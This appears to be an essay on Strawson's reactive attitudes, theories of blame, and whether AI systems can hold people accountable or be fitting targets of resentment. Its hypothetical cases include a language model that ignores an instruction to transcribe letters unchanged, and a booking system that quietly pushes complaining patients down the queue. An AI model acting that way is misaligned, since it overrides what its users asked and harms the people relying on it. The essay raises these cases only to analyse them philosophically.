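# Reactive attitudes and whether AI can take part in moral accountability

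## Strawson's account of responsibility

Reactive attitudes are emotional responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that someone's actions show. The standard example is resentment, which people feel towards someone who has wronged them. They feel indignation at a wrong done to somebody else and guilt over a wrong of their own. Gratitude is also a reactive attitude. The British philosopher P. F. Strawson named these attitudes in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) and argued that nobody can say what moral responsibility is without referring to them. His lecture inspired a great deal of later work on the subject, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*.

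In this literature, accountability is the part of moral life in which people blame one another, ask for acknowledgement and expect amends. An AI system can write a reproach or an apology, and its actions can leave people worse off, yet it may feel no resentment or guilt. If those feelings are as central to accountability as Strawson thought, a system without them may be unable to hold anyone accountable, and people may be mistaken to try to hold it accountable. Or the feelings may matter less than he thought. Deciding between these possibilities requires a fairly exact understanding of his account, which concerns only human beings.

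### The trodden hand and the demand for good will

Strawson wanted to settle an old dispute about determinism, the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including human decisions. One side held that if determinism is true, nobody deserves blame. The other held that blame would still serve a purpose because it influences behaviour. Strawson thought this defence left out something vital. He temporarily set both theories aside and described how people feel when others treat them well or badly.

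Suppose someone treads on your hand. The pain can be just as bad whether he did it by accident while trying to help you, out of contempt, or from a wish to hurt you, but contempt and malice provoke a kind and degree of resentment that an accident does not. Resentment therefore depends not only on the size of the injury but also on what the act shows about his regard for you, which philosophers now call his quality of will. Sometimes, as with insults and deliberate rudeness, the attitude is nearly the whole of the injury. Gratitude also depends on the other person's attitude. You feel grateful to someone who meant to do you good, but you feel no such gratitude if the benefit was a side effect of a plan with another aim.

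Strawson saw a demand behind these feelings. People expect some degree of good will from those they deal with, more from a lover than from a stranger in a shop, and they react when it is missing. He identified the demand with the readiness to react: "The making of the demand is the proneness to such attitudes." Read strictly, this excludes anything that lacks that readiness. A parking meter displays a request for payment but makes no demand in Strawson's sense, because it is not prone to resentment. It is harder to say whether the same is true of a system that can argue fluently about right and wrong.

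People react differently to a failure to meet the demand, depending on their position. The person whose hand was trodden on resents the one who did it. A bystander with no stake may be indignant on the victim's behalf, and Strawson thought this capacity to react for others was why the attitude deserved the name "moral". The person who trod on the hand may feel compunction, guilt, remorse or shame at his own failure to meet the demand. Strawson called these the personal, vicarious and self-reactive attitudes. He thought they were humanly connected, so that a person with only some of them would fall outside ordinary humanity.

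On Strawson's account, someone who asks for forgiveness is partly admitting that others could properly resent the attitude they showed, and partly disowning that attitude for the future. Someone who forgives accepts that the other person has disowned the attitude, and gives up the resentment. An apology therefore changes how two people relate to each other, and saying the words is only part of it.

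### Excuses, exemptions and the objective attitude

Strawson distinguished two groups of reasons why resentment can be misplaced. They are now called excuses and exemptions, terms the philosopher Gary Watson introduced in 1987.

An excuse is a plea about the act. "He didn't know", "he was pushed" and "they left him no alternative" all suggest that the agent could have caused the injury while showing as much good will as anyone could ask. He is still a fully responsible person, but is not responsible for this injury. An exemption is a plea that the agent is not someone of whom others can demand good will. It can be temporary, as when he acted under post-hypnotic suggestion or was not himself, or lasting, as when he is a small child, lives in a world of delusion, or has no moral sense.

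Bennett (2008), in *Accountability (II)*, gave reasons for drawing the lines there, and Strawson himself approved of the exposition. Reactive feelings get their value from their role in ordinary adult relationships, so they are out of place towards someone incapable of such relationships. They also express how much people care about one another's attitudes, so they are out of place where the behaviour did not show the attitude it seemed to show. Bennett added that such feelings are not compulsory even where they are in place, so an agent can be a proper object of resentment although nobody resents it.

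When people exempt someone, they tend to adopt what Strawson called the objective attitude. They see him as something to be "managed or handled or cured or trained", or avoided. Bennett described the core of this attitude as an inquiry into how a thing is built and how it works. The objective attitude can include fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. Strawson wrote that you can fight, talk to and even negotiate with a person you see wholly in this way, but you cannot quarrel with him and can only pretend to reason with him. The opposite stance is the participant attitude, that of someone involved in a relationship with another person.

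Most dealings with software are objective in this sense. Engineers find out why a system misbehaved, then restrict or alter it, and the word "trained" applies literally to a language model. But a conversation with a language model outwardly resembles participation, which is partly why the model's status is hard to settle.

Strawson did not draw a sharp line between the participant and objective attitudes. Normal adults can take the objective attitude towards each other for a while, out of curiosity, for reasons of policy, or for relief from the strains of involvement. A psychoanalyst suspends ordinary moral reactions to a patient in order to make the suspension unnecessary. Parents constantly move between the two attitudes because their children are still becoming capable of the full range of attitudes. As Strawson put it, "rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances". His account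 therefore allows someone to become a member of the moral community gradually.

Strawson's exemptions cover children and people suffering from delusions, but they do not mention machines. He drew up his list with human beings in view, so this omission does not settle whether machines are exempt. *Taking the Straight Path* (De Mesel, 2022) recounts a similar objection that Rajendra Prasad made in 1995 to Strawson's argument about determinism. Prasad objected that Strawson had shown only that determinism does not bring any of the listed pleas into play, and that something absent from the list might still make reactive attitudes inappropriate by itself. Strawson conceded the point.

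### Two readings of the dependence claim

Strawson concluded that the whole framework of attitudes "neither calls for, nor permits, an external 'rational' justification". He thought people can criticise and amend their practice from inside, but cannot sensibly stand outside it and ask whether to have one.

Many readers have taken Strawson's reason to be psychological, because human beings cannot give the attitudes up. Others have taken it to be conceptual, because nobody can assess a whole practice using notions that the practice itself constitutes. Hieronymi (2020), in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, thinks neither reading is right on its own, because neither would lead one to expect Strawson to accuse his opponent twice of a kind of contradiction, as he does in the central passage. On her interpretation, the argument depends on a picture of what moral demands and moral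 relationships are. The difference matters for machines because people can withhold resentment from a chatbot without much strain, so an argument from what they cannot give up would not apply to it. If Hieronymi is right, one can at least ask whether a machine can stand in the sort of relationship that carries moral demands.

Readers also disagree about whether the practice of holding people responsible determines who is responsible, or whether facts about the agent make the practice appropriate.

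Watson gave the first answer its best-known wording in 1987, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes: "It is not that we hold people responsible because they are responsible". On his reading of Strawson, the practice of holding people responsible expresses their concerns and demands about how others treat them, and being responsible has to be understood through that practice.

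If the practice of holding people responsible determines who is responsible, an obvious worry is that the practice can never be wrong. Patrick Todd pressed this worry in *Strawson, Moral Responsibility, and the "Order of Explanation"* (2016). He argued that people could then, it seems, make the severely mentally ill responsible just by holding them responsible, which is absurd. He compared the case to humour. Laughter seems to help determine what is funny, since it could hardly turn out that nothing people have ever laughed at was funny, but genocide would not become funny if people started laughing at it.

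De Mesel and Heyndels, in *The Facts and Practices of Moral Responsibility*, replied by splitting the claim in two. On what they call the obtainment thesis, holding someone responsible makes that person responsible. They agree that this is implausible, since it leaves no room for blaming someone by mistake. On the criterion thesis, which they defend and attribute to Strawson, the practice fixes only what counts as being responsible, and the world settles who meets the standard. Their answer to Todd then runs as follows:

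1. The practice of holding people responsible determines the criteria for being responsible.
2. One present criterion is the possession of certain mental capacities, which the severely mentally ill lack.
3. If people knowingly and systematically held those without the capacities responsible, the capacities would no longer be a criterion.
4. A concept with such different criteria is a different concept, which they write as "responsible*".
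5. So the severely mentally ill would then be responsible*, and they would still not be responsible.

They illustrate the idea with witches. Practice determines what a woman would have to be like to be a witch (have evil magic powers and a broomstick), but it does not follow that any witches exist.

This reply works against Todd's case because the change he imagined is so drastic that it is natural to speak of a new concept. It works less well against slow change. De Mesel and Heyndels accept that the concept of responsibility has evolved and that sameness of meaning comes in degrees, so if a practice expanded over decades, its concept might count as a modified version of the old one or as a new one, with no sharp line between the two. A gradual extension of responsibility to machines would be this kind of change.

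Strawson's account also raises a political worry. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025) discusses Jules Holroyd's argument that an account which defines responsibility by a community's internal practice is poorly equipped to accommodate the standpoints of neurodivergent people, whom Strawson's talk of the "insane" sets apart. If a community has inherited the practice of excluding a group, that practice is poor evidence about the group's members. The same applies to machines, if any turn out to have the relevant capacities.

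On the other reading, whether resentment is appropriate depends on prior facts about the agent. Just as fear fits something dangerous, resentment fits only certain kinds of agent. Agule (2017), in *Responsibility, Reasons-responsiveness, and History*, holds that someone is a fitting target of resentment, indignation and guilt if and only if, when they acted, they had the capacities to recognise and act on reasons, particularly moral ones. This explains why people exempt children, whose capacities are still developing, and some of the mentally ill, whose capacities are compromised.

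Strawson's later writings are closer to this than his reputation suggests. In his reply to Prasad, he listed what it takes to act responsibly. The agent was under no overwhelming compulsion, had the resources and the opportunity to do otherwise, knew what he was doing, was aware of other possibilities, and chose in the light of his beliefs, preferences and attitudes, including moral attitudes. The list does not include anyone's resentment. De Mesel explains this by separating how the concept of responsibility works, which the conditions describe, from why people have it, which the reactive attitudes explain. On this reading, people have the concept because they care about the quality of will with which others act, and compulsion or ignorance matters because it bears on that quality.

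R. Jay Wallace, in work from the 1990s that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, took a position between the two readings. He found it hard to make sense of facts about responsibility wholly separate from human practice, but he thought a commitment to fairness organises that practice. On his view, whether someone is responsible depends on whether it would be fair to hold them responsible, and a community can be wrong about that.

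Suppose a clinic's booking system quietly moves patients who complain to the back of the queue. The obtainment thesis implies that the system is responsible if patients steadily resent it and are disposed to go on resenting it. That cannot be right, if only because people also get angry at printers, which are not responsible for what they do. On the criterion thesis, one would work out what the present practice requires of a responsible agent and check whether the system qualifies. For Agule, this means examining the system's capacity to recognise moral reasons and act on them, while for Wallace it means asking whether it would be fair to hold the system to the demand, which depends partly on whether anything can be unfair to a booking system.

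For most purposes, the criterion thesis and Agule's view both require an investigator to examine the machine itself. They differ in two situations. If a whole society came to treat machines as accountable, Agule could say that the society was wrong, while De Mesel and Heyndels might have to say that it had started using another concept. The second situation, which is probably more pressing, is that a machine might be able to recognise moral reasons without being able to feel guilt, or the reverse. Human beings usually have both abilities, so people have rarely needed to decide which one the practice requires. If facts about agents settle the question, there is an answer to find, but if practice supplies the criteria, there may be no answer yet, and people will in effect create one as the practice develops.

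### Attributability, answerability and accountability

"Responsible" has more than one sense, and much confusion about machines comes from switching between them. Watson distinguished attributability from accountability in 1996. David Shoemaker argued in 2011 that a complete theory also needs answerability, which others had conflated with attributability. Some philosophers doubt that these are separate concepts, but the labels are useful even if they mark aspects of a single one.

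Suppose that Daniel reads his flatmate Ruth's diary and repeats the most entertaining parts at a dinner party. What he did is *attributable* to him if it expresses his own desires, values or character. It seems to, since he evidently cares more about telling a good story than about Ruth's privacy. Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, similarly describes Watson's notion as a matter of who the person is and where she stands on questions of value. Daniel is *answerable* if Ruth can properly ask him for his reasons. He may say that he thought everyone already knew, and they can then argue about whether that was true and whether it would have justified what he did. He is *accountable* if Ruth may properly blame him and demand acknowledgement or repair, such as an apology and a word with the other guests. Watson held that questions of fairness arise at this last point, because blame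 and sanctions can make a person's life go worse.

Small changes to the story separate the three. If Daniel acted from an envy of Ruth that he himself thinks baseless, the act still reveals something about him, but when she asks for his reason, he can offer only a cause. Or he might have grown up in a house where nobody had any privacy and people used every confidence against each other. He can still explain what he was thinking, and the act is still his. But if his upbringing made it overwhelmingly difficult for him to learn respect for other people's secrets, then on Watson's view Ruth has grounds to moderate her blame.

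Strawson's reactive attitudes most plainly concern responsibility in the sense of accountability, though there is some disagreement about what accountability is based on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier *Moral Responsibility* (2004) describes one view on which holding someone responsible fundamentally means expecting an acknowledgement or an exonerating explanation from them. On this view, the reactive attitudes rest on that expectation. If that is correct, answerability is more central to holding people responsible than resentment is.

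A machine could easily be responsible in one sense but not in another. Its conduct might express stable dispositions, and it might produce explanations on request (whether these identify the real causes of its conduct is a separate issue), even though no one could fairly blame it.

### Three questions about machines

Watson also remarked that a person is responsible *to* others *for* something. *Holding others responsible* starts from the observation that philosophers have mostly neglected the "others". The story of the diary needs both Ruth and Daniel, and a machine might be a candidate for either role.

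Whether a machine can hold others accountable depends on whether it can take Ruth's place, and producing a reproach is not obviously enough for that. *Holding others responsible* distinguishes regarding someone as a responsible agent from holding that person responsible for particular conduct. Software that flags a false expense claim picks out particular conduct, but it need not regard the claimant as a responsible agent, or as anything else. *Moral and Criminal Responsibility*, a chapter that draws on Watson's work, adds that anyone who calls on others to answer must be ready to listen to what they say.

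To decide whether people can hold a machine accountable, one needs to know whether its conduct can show good or ill will, whether it can understand a moral demand, and whether it must be able to feel guilty when it has failed to meet one. Whether a machine can hold people accountable is a separate question, and the answer may differ. A five-year-old can complain bitterly, and with good reason, about a broken promise years before anyone would hold him fully accountable for breaking one.

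Moral accountability may require felt indignation and guilt, or functional stand-ins may be enough. A stand-in is a state with the causes and effects of one of these emotions, whether or not anything is felt. It might be enough for holding others responsible but not for being held responsible, or the reverse. Strawson gives a little support to the view that feeling is unnecessary. He denied that a readiness to see offenders punished, or to accept punishment oneself, always comes with "indignant boilings or remorseful pangs", and he placed such readiness on a continuum with other kinds of attitudes and feelings. But he had in mind people who do have such feelings on other occasions. He did not consider whether a state could belong on that continuum in a creature that never felt anything.

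## What holding someone accountable consists in, and whether it needs emotion

Strawson equated making a demand on someone with being prone to resentment and its relatives. If he was right, there is a short argument that an unfeeling machine cannot hold anyone accountable:

1. To hold someone accountable for a wrong is to feel resentment or indignation about it, or to be disposed to feel them.
2. A system without emotions does not feel resentment or indignation and has no disposition to feel them.
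3. So a system without emotions cannot hold anyone accountable.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is close to a definition. (Whether a given language model lacks emotions is an empirical question that the argument leaves open.) Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends almost entirely on the first premise.

Strawson's lecture gives that premise limited support. Strawson began with resentment and hurt feelings because he thought that punishment and moral condemnation "permit, where they do not imply, a certain detachment". He later argued that condemnation makes sense only against a background of less detached attitudes, but that claim is about the practice as a whole, so it still allows a person to condemn a particular wrong with detachment.

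Later philosophers have mostly approached the premise by asking what blame is. They mean the blame that people direct at one another for wrongdoing, not the causal sense in which a hurricane is to blame for a wrecked harbour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) sorts theories by the mental state or activity they identify with blame, and the theories differ a good deal in how much feeling they require.

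One example helps to compare them. Joan, an analyst, spends a week on a pricing study and sends it to her manager, Graham. Two days later he forwards it to the director as something he put together, and when the director congratulates him, he replies that it took most of the week. Joan finds out and becomes curt with him. Graham pastes the whole thread into a language model and asks how to make her less difficult. The model answers that he took credit for her work and owes her an apology. Assume the model has read the thread correctly and feels nothing.

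### Blame as a verdict

On the simplest theories, to blame someone is to judge them. J. J. C. Smart (1961) compared dispraise to grading apples, and thought that blame also implies that the person is responsible for the fault. Michael Zimmerman described the judgement as finding a debit in someone's moral ledger. Pamela Hieronymi (2004) identified blame with the judgement that someone has shown ill will.

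None of this rules out the model. *Persuasive blame and third party blame* (Stafford, 2015) summarised a psychological theory in which people assign blame by detecting a bad event, then considering whether an agent caused it, whether he meant to, and what he was obliged and able to do. A language model can work through the same list. Joan's name is no longer on the study, Graham sent it on, his remark to the director makes an oversight very unlikely, and he could easily have credited her.

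A model may only produce sentences that would express judgements if a person wrote them, without making any judgements itself. In *The point of blaming AI systems*, Altehenger and Menges discuss people who blame machines, but they also assume, following the philosopher Christian List, that many existing systems have states that encode how things are, along with goals and a capacity to act on both. They think this gives such systems minds only in a minimal sense. If they are right, the model's answer can express a judgement, and on a purely cognitive theory it is blame.

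Most philosophers now think that holding someone accountable takes more than judging that they did wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a criminal who sees that his partner's act was wrong but admires its skill. Graham's deputy might likewise read the thread, agree that Graham cheated Joan, and make a note of the technique. Watson complained in 1987 that purely cognitive theories make people who blame look like "moral clerks" who record faults from a detached standpoint, a description that fits the model rather well.

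The model's answer goes further than a clerk's record in that it includes the claim that Graham owes Joan an apology. Owing amends is a matter of accountability, whereas a remark about his vanity would concern only attributability. Still, reporting a debt is different from demanding payment. An auditor who finds that a company owes a supplier £4,000 has not asked for the money, and she may not care whether the supplier gets it.

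### Emotion, or the belief that it would be fitting

R. Jay Wallace developed a detailed theory that bases accountability on emotion. On his view, people hold someone responsible if they respond to that person's conduct with resentment, indignation or guilt, or if they judge that such a response would be appropriate, but blaming someone requires actually feeling one of these emotions. Among other philosophers, Susan Wolf and David Shoemaker emphasise anger, Macalester Bell includes contempt, and Douglas Portmore thinks disappointment or disapproval is enough.

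Wallace's second clause makes the first premise false as stated. If the model judges that indignation toward Graham would be fitting, it holds him responsible, even though it feels no indignation and does not blame him. So even a theory built on Strawson's reactive attitudes implies that an unfeeling system can do at least part of what the argument rules out.

A defender of the argument can reply that nobody grasps what it is for indignation to be fitting without having felt it. A man born without a sense of smell knows that sour milk smells disgusting, and he can usually identify a sour carton from the date and other people's faces, but he may misjudge an unfamiliar cheese. A language model is in a similar position, because it has learned what makes people indignant from a vast amount of human writing. That seems enough for a sound judgement about Graham, whose offence is an ordinary one.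 It is less reassuring for cases where people have not yet reacted in any settled way.

George Sher has another objection to the emotional theories. People blame Nero for the burning of Rome without feeling much about him, and they can blame someone they love without hostility. Wallace answers that such people merely judge Nero blameworthy. Another possible answer is that someone can be in an emotional state without feeling it at the time.

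Agule develops a view of this second kind. He says a reactive attitude has four elements: an assessment of the other person's quality of will, a characteristic feeling, dispositions to act, and an altered way of seeing the person. Someone who resents a colleague more readily notices the colleague's other faults, such as a grating voice, and gives him less credit for his virtues. Agule thinks the feeling may be usual but not necessary. He also distinguishes episodes of resentment from a standing disposition to have them, so Joan can resent Graham all winter while mostly thinking about other things.

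This helps the emotional theory with the case of Nero, but it weakens the argument against machines. If resentment can exist without a noticeable feeling, a machine's lack of feeling does not by itself prove that it lacks resentment. The defender may insist that unfelt resentment counts only in creatures that sometimes feel it. Agule asks whether anyone could be in the standing state without ever having an episode, but does not pursue the question.

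### Changed relationships, desires and protest

T. M. Scanlon's 2008 theory of blame doesn't require any particular emotion. On his account, Joan blames Graham if she judges that he has acted in a way that impairs their relationship and therefore revises her attitudes and intentions towards him. She might, for example, start copying in the director whenever she sends him drafts. Altehenger and Menges mention calmly unfriending someone on social media as a form of blame that seems dispassionate.

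By this standard, the model's answer alone is only a verdict. If Graham next asks for a birthday message to his sister and the model helps him exactly as before, nothing between them has changed. But suppose the model remembers earlier conversations. It is now somewhat more cautious about his accounts of who did what, and it declines to help him list the pricing study among his achievements. If it does this because of how he treated Joan, it comes much closer to Scanlon's description.

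Sher objected that Scanlon's theory doesn't explain how people can blame strangers, such as an unknown car thief, with whom they have no relationship to revise. Scanlon replied that all rational agents stand in a moral relationship to one another, which would include the model only if it is a rational agent in the required sense. Wallace objected that the theory "leaves the blame out of blame" because it omits opprobrium. A bank that lowers a customer's credit limit after a missed payment has revised its dealings with him on good grounds, but few people would call that blame.

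Sher's own theory combines a belief with a desire. The blamer believes that someone acted wrongly and wishes that he had not, and the wish comes from a general commitment to morality. Together, the belief and the wish explain why people who blame are liable to get angry, reprimand the offender and ask for an apology. The blamer need not be emotional, so the theory may seem to allow for machines that blame. Altehenger and Menges are sympathetic to the idea that AI systems have desires. But on their minimal definition, a desire is a goal that a system acts to bring about, and Sher's desire is about the past. Nothing the model does could change whether Graham gave Joan the credit two weeks ago, so it is unclear what would count as the model wishing that he had.

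Angela Smith doubts that the belief and the desire amount to blame even in human beings. A criminal's mother may believe that her son did wrong and strongly wish that he had not, without blaming him. Smith holds that blame is a form of protest. Hieronymi, in a 2001 paper that predates her work on judgement, and Matthew Talbert also connect blame with protest, but they think the protest usually takes the form of resentment or its expression. Smith thinks blame can consist of the kind of change in attitudes and intentions that Scanlon described, as long as the change serves as a protest, and that no particular emotion is required.

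Whether the model protests depends partly on what happens next. Brink and Nelkin (2024), in *The Nature and Significance of Blame*, describe silent protest as rehearsing the wrong to oneself, refusing to come to accept it, and inwardly voicing demands. Making noise about something is not enough, since a smoke alarm does that without refusing to accept the fire. Suppose Graham writes back that every manager does this. If the model immediately agrees and drafts a stern note to Joan about her tone, its first answer was not a protest. If it keeps to its view and explains why his reply does not help his case, it is doing something that at least resembles protest.

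Michael McKenna treats blame as a move in a conversation. In his example, Leslie tells a prejudiced joke, Daphne takes her to task, and Leslie may then explain herself or apologise. Daphne need not be indignant. The model's answer to Graham could play the same role as Daphne's rebuke, since Graham can reply to it. Brink and Nelkin object that too many responses could play this role. Daphne might sincerely ask whether Leslie realised what the joke implied, which is a sensible reply but does not seem to be blame. A model that asked Graham whether he had meant to leave out Joan's name would also be taking part in the conversation without blaming him.

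Derk Pereboom goes furthest in removing anger from blame. He denies that wrongdoers deserve blame in the basic sense that many people have in mind, and in 2021 he proposed a kind of blame that consists in moral protest, involves no retributive emotion and aims at what comes after the wrong. The model's answer fits this account well because it identifies what Graham did, gives him a reason to see it differently, and directs him towards repairing things with Joan. It is uncertain whether an unfeeling system can protest, or can only produce the words of a protest because they tend to have good effects.

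That qualification matters because of an old objection to justifying blame by its usefulness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* observes that on such a view, people deserve criticism only in the way a faulty machine or a cracked mug does. If a developer trained the model to criticise users because criticism improves their conduct, the model's remarks to Graham might be a way of managing him, which would mean taking the objective attitude towards him, however politely. Protest avoids this insofar as it addresses Graham as someone who can understand the complaint and answer it.

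Brink and Nelkin propose that all cases of blame share a core, which consists of the belief that someone is blameworthy and an aversive attitude based on that belief. Anger, reproach and demands for apology normally follow from this core, though fear or prudence can suppress them. The attitude can be as mild as what readers feel about Agamemnon for sacrificing his daughter, and only indifference is too weak to count. Fear of a wrongdoer does not count because it responds to the danger he poses rather than to his guilt.

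On one version of their proposal, the aversive attitude is an emotion, so the unfeeling model does not blame Graham. On the other version, it is a stance of holding something against someone. They compare this stance to loving baseball, which the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel analyses as living in a certain way, such as enjoying games, making time for them and caring how they turn out. A system might conceivably have enough of the right dispositions to hold something against someone, but one message to Graham would be weak evidence that it does.

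Applied to that message, the accounts give these results:

| Account | What the blamer needs | The model's message to Graham |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement (Smart, Zimmerman) | A belief that he did wrong and is responsible for it | Blame, if the model has beliefs |
| Moral emotion (Wallace) | Resentment, indignation or guilt. A belief that one of these would be fitting is enough for holding responsible | Holds him responsible but does not blame him |
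| Changed relationship (Scanlon) | A judgement that he has impaired a relationship, and revised attitudes and intentions because of it | A verdict, unless the model then treats him differently for that reason |
| Belief and desire (Sher) | A belief that he did wrong and a morally based wish that he had not | A verdict, unless the model can have such a wish |
| Protest through resentment (Hieronymi, Talbert) | Resentment or a similar attitude that protests against the wrong | A verdict, if only such attitudes can carry the protest |
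| Protest through changed attitudes (Smith) | Revised attitudes or intentions that serve as protest | A verdict, unless the model revises its dealings with him as a protest |
| Protest without anger (Pereboom) | A forward-looking moral protest | Blame, if it is a real protest |
| Core attitude (Brink and Nelkin) | A belief that he is blameworthy, with an aversive emotion or a stance of holding it against him | A verdict on the emotional version, possibly blame on the other |

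### Gandhi, King and the renunciation of resentment

The philosophical theories rely heavily on invented cases, but some real people have confronted wrongdoers while trying not to resent them. In 1987, Watson gave Gandhi and Martin Luther King as examples. He thought they stood up to their oppressors and held them responsible without vindictiveness, and he suggested that the retributive sentiments might be separable from the practice Strawson described. If they are, the first premise looks wrong even for human beings.

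Gandhi and King both counselled forgiveness and love in place of anger, hate or vindictiveness, as Goldman (2012) notes in *The Justification of Antagonistic Response to Wrongdoing*. Levine, in *notes on the metaphysics of Gandhi and King*, quotes testimony in which Gandhi agreed that satyagraha, his method of nonviolent resistance, meant inviting suffering on oneself and doing no violence to anybody else. King told his opponents, "We will not hate you, but we will not obey your evil laws" (quoted at the start of PEN America's *A Moral Revolution*). King renounces hatred here but still accuses his opponents of wrongdoing, and the accusation is just as strong without the hatred.

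It does not follow that King lacked the emotion. A promise not to hate is most naturally made by someone who might. King, in *Pilgrimage to Nonviolence*, recalled growing up "abhorring" both segregation and the barbarous acts that came from it, and he had passed places where mobs had lynched Black people. Abhorrence of an institution is not resentment of a person, but it is a long way from detachment. In a sermon on the text "Father, forgive them; for they know not what they do", King still described millions of Black Americans as crucified by "conscientious blindness". Strawson took forgiving to involve forswearing resentment, and a person can hardly forswear what he has no tendency to feel. (The text is a slightly awkward one, since not knowing what one does is usually an excuse, which would leave nothing to forgive.)

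So King probably controlled an emotion he was prone to. A defender of the first premise can accept this, because the premise mentions a disposition to feel resentment as well as the feeling, and King had the disposition.

The case still casts doubt on the premise if we imagine that King's discipline succeeded completely. Suppose that after years of practice he lost even the tendency to resent the people who jailed him, but kept naming what they did, refusing to cooperate with it and demanding that they stop. The premise implies that he would no longer have been holding them accountable once the tendency was gone. That is very hard to believe, because his opponents would have noticed no change, and the people he acted for would have noticed no important one.

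The imagined King has lost his resentment, but he still loves his opponents, grieves for the victims and abhors the laws. Gandhi and King also backed their demands by accepting suffering, which showed that the wrong mattered to them. The model lost nothing by telling Graham the truth, and nothing in the example suggests that it would have accepted a loss. The examples of Gandhi and King are therefore good evidence that accountability does not require resentment, but much weaker evidence that it does not require any emotion.

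### Whether a cold verdict leaves out what matters

Wallace holds that a verdict without emotion is not enough, because the emotion changes what the judgement means by giving it an expressive significance that the bare judgement lacks. If Joan tells Graham in a level voice that he misrepresented the authorship of the study, he may treat the remark like any other feedback, whereas if she is visibly angry, he learns that he has wronged somebody. On this view, the model has delivered the information without blaming anyone.

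Hieronymi (2004) argues, by contrast, that blame gets its force from the content of the judgement rather than from the emotion that accompanies it. Suppose Joan judges that Graham showed her ill will. Her emotion is an unpleasant disturbance in her, and it is hard to see why that should weigh so heavily on him. But if her judgement is true, the two no longer stand in a relation of mutual regard, which would be serious however calmly somebody pointed it out. On this view, a correct judgement from a system without feelings could carry the full force of blame.

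Agule thinks this goes too far, since friends often blame each other for small things without losing their regard for each other. Such blame still stings, which he explains by his fourth element, the altered way of seeing. People want others to dwell on their strengths, and they dislike being seen mainly in the light of a wrong. If this is right, the sting depends on there being somebody whose view of him Graham cares about. He may well wince at the model's answer, but most likely because it shows him how Joan sees him and how the director would see him if she knew.

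That is still a considerable force, and it may be enough for some purposes. An essay in the Boston Review treats holding one another accountable as the way in which people who act together keep their joint action on course. When one of them fails to mind what he is doing, they must settle what happened before they can decide whether to go on. In Joan's office, that means establishing who wrote the study, putting her name on it and getting Graham to apologise. A cool and accurate account of the thread may serve this better than an angry one, because Graham will find it harder to dismiss as a grudge. But the essay has members of the group in mind, who share the undertaking and have to decide whether to continue it. The model helps them to hold Graham accountable, and it does not follow that the model is one of those who hold him accountable. (Whether it would be entitled to reproach him is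 a further matter.)

Brink and Nelkin let us accept much of what Wallace says about the importance of emotion without accepting the first premise. Emotional reactions can be normal consequences of blame and account for much of its effect on people without being blame itself. Brink and Nelkin still think that blame excludes indifference, and the example of the criminal who admires his partner's work suggests that they are right. This points to a weaker premise, that holding someone accountable for a wrong requires caring about the wrong. Unlike the moral clerk, the perfectly disciplined King meets this requirement.

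With the weaker premise, the argument against machine blamers also needs the claim that a system without emotions cannot care about anything, which is no longer a matter of definition. Brink and Nelkin discuss Agnieszka Jaworska's account, on which caring about something involves being disposed to worry when it is in danger, to feel relief when the danger passes, and to act to protect it. A system without emotions could have only the last disposition, so on her account it would not care whether Joan gets her apology. They also mention Jeffrey Seidman's view that these dispositions are unified by the carer's taking the thing as a source of reasons. Someone who held that view could ask whether the model takes the wrong done to Joan as a source of reasons across many situations, including ones where Graham would prefer that it didn't, and could treat the missing worry and relief as less important.

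## Whether resentment toward an AI system can be fitting

A machine can also be the wrongdoer. Suppose Priya is making a family book from her late father's letters. She gives a language model photographs of them and asks it to transcribe them without changing anything. It corrects his spelling throughout and replaces his dialect word for "grandmother" with the standard one. She notices at the fourth letter and is furious.

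She can obviously be angry with the model, but it is less clear that resentment toward it can be *fitting*, in the way amusement fits a funny joke. Fittingness is different from usefulness. Her anger may lead her to check the other letters, or it may just spoil her evening, but neither effect bears on whether the model showed the kind of disregard that resentment responds to. As Tollon (2022) points out in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, people do not necessarily stop feeling an emotion once they have decided it is unfitting.

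Priya may not have thought about the people who built the model. If she were really angry with them, her resentment would raise no new question, since it would be ordinary resentment toward people. But *Rage Against the Machine* (2023), on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), questions whether such reactions are aimed only at designers, and whether emotions aimed at the machine itself are irrational.

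The usual case against her resentment is an argument that AI systems are exempt:

1. Resentment toward an agent is fitting only if the agent can show good or ill will and can understand a moral demand.
2. AI systems cannot show good or ill will.
3. AI systems cannot understand a moral demand.
4. So resentment toward an AI system is not fitting.

The argument claims that AI systems lack a will and that they don't understand demands. Either claim is enough for the conclusion if the opening premise is true, so an opponent who accepts that premise has to refute both. The argument also concerns a kind of agent rather than a particular act. If it is sound, Priya doesn't need to find out why the model changed the spelling to judge whether resentment is fitting, just as nobody needs to ask why a baby threw its food.

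### Moral address and Robert Harris

Strawson listed the people whom others exempt from resentment, but he said little about why an inability to understand should matter. In his 1987 essay *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil*, Watson suggested that it matters because reactive attitudes are a form of moral address. To resent someone is, at least implicitly, to make a demand of them, and a demand makes sense only if its target can understand it. A two-year-old understands "no" and cries when someone shouts, but does not yet grasp that other people have a claim to be treated with regard, and so cannot understand the demand implicit in resentment.

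Watson then tested the idea on the case of Robert Harris. In 1978, Harris and his brother took a car from two teenage boys in San Diego to use in a bank robbery. Harris shot both boys dead and later ate the hamburgers they had been having for lunch. If moral address requires a listener who shares some basic moral outlook with the speaker, Harris seems unsuited to it, because he seems to have rejected that outlook altogether. But it would be perverse to exempt him for that reason, since his contempt for his victims is exactly what people resent. The philosopher Robert H. Wallace (not R. Jay Wallace) considers this implication, that extreme evil would exempt an agent, one of two damning problems for Strawson's theory.

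Harris's childhood also complicates the case. His father beat him, his mother came to reject him, and his sister remembered a boy who had wanted affection. Watson thought that readers who learn this see Harris as a victim as well as a victimiser, rather than simply ceasing to condemn him. They may also suspect that they would have turned out no better after such a childhood.

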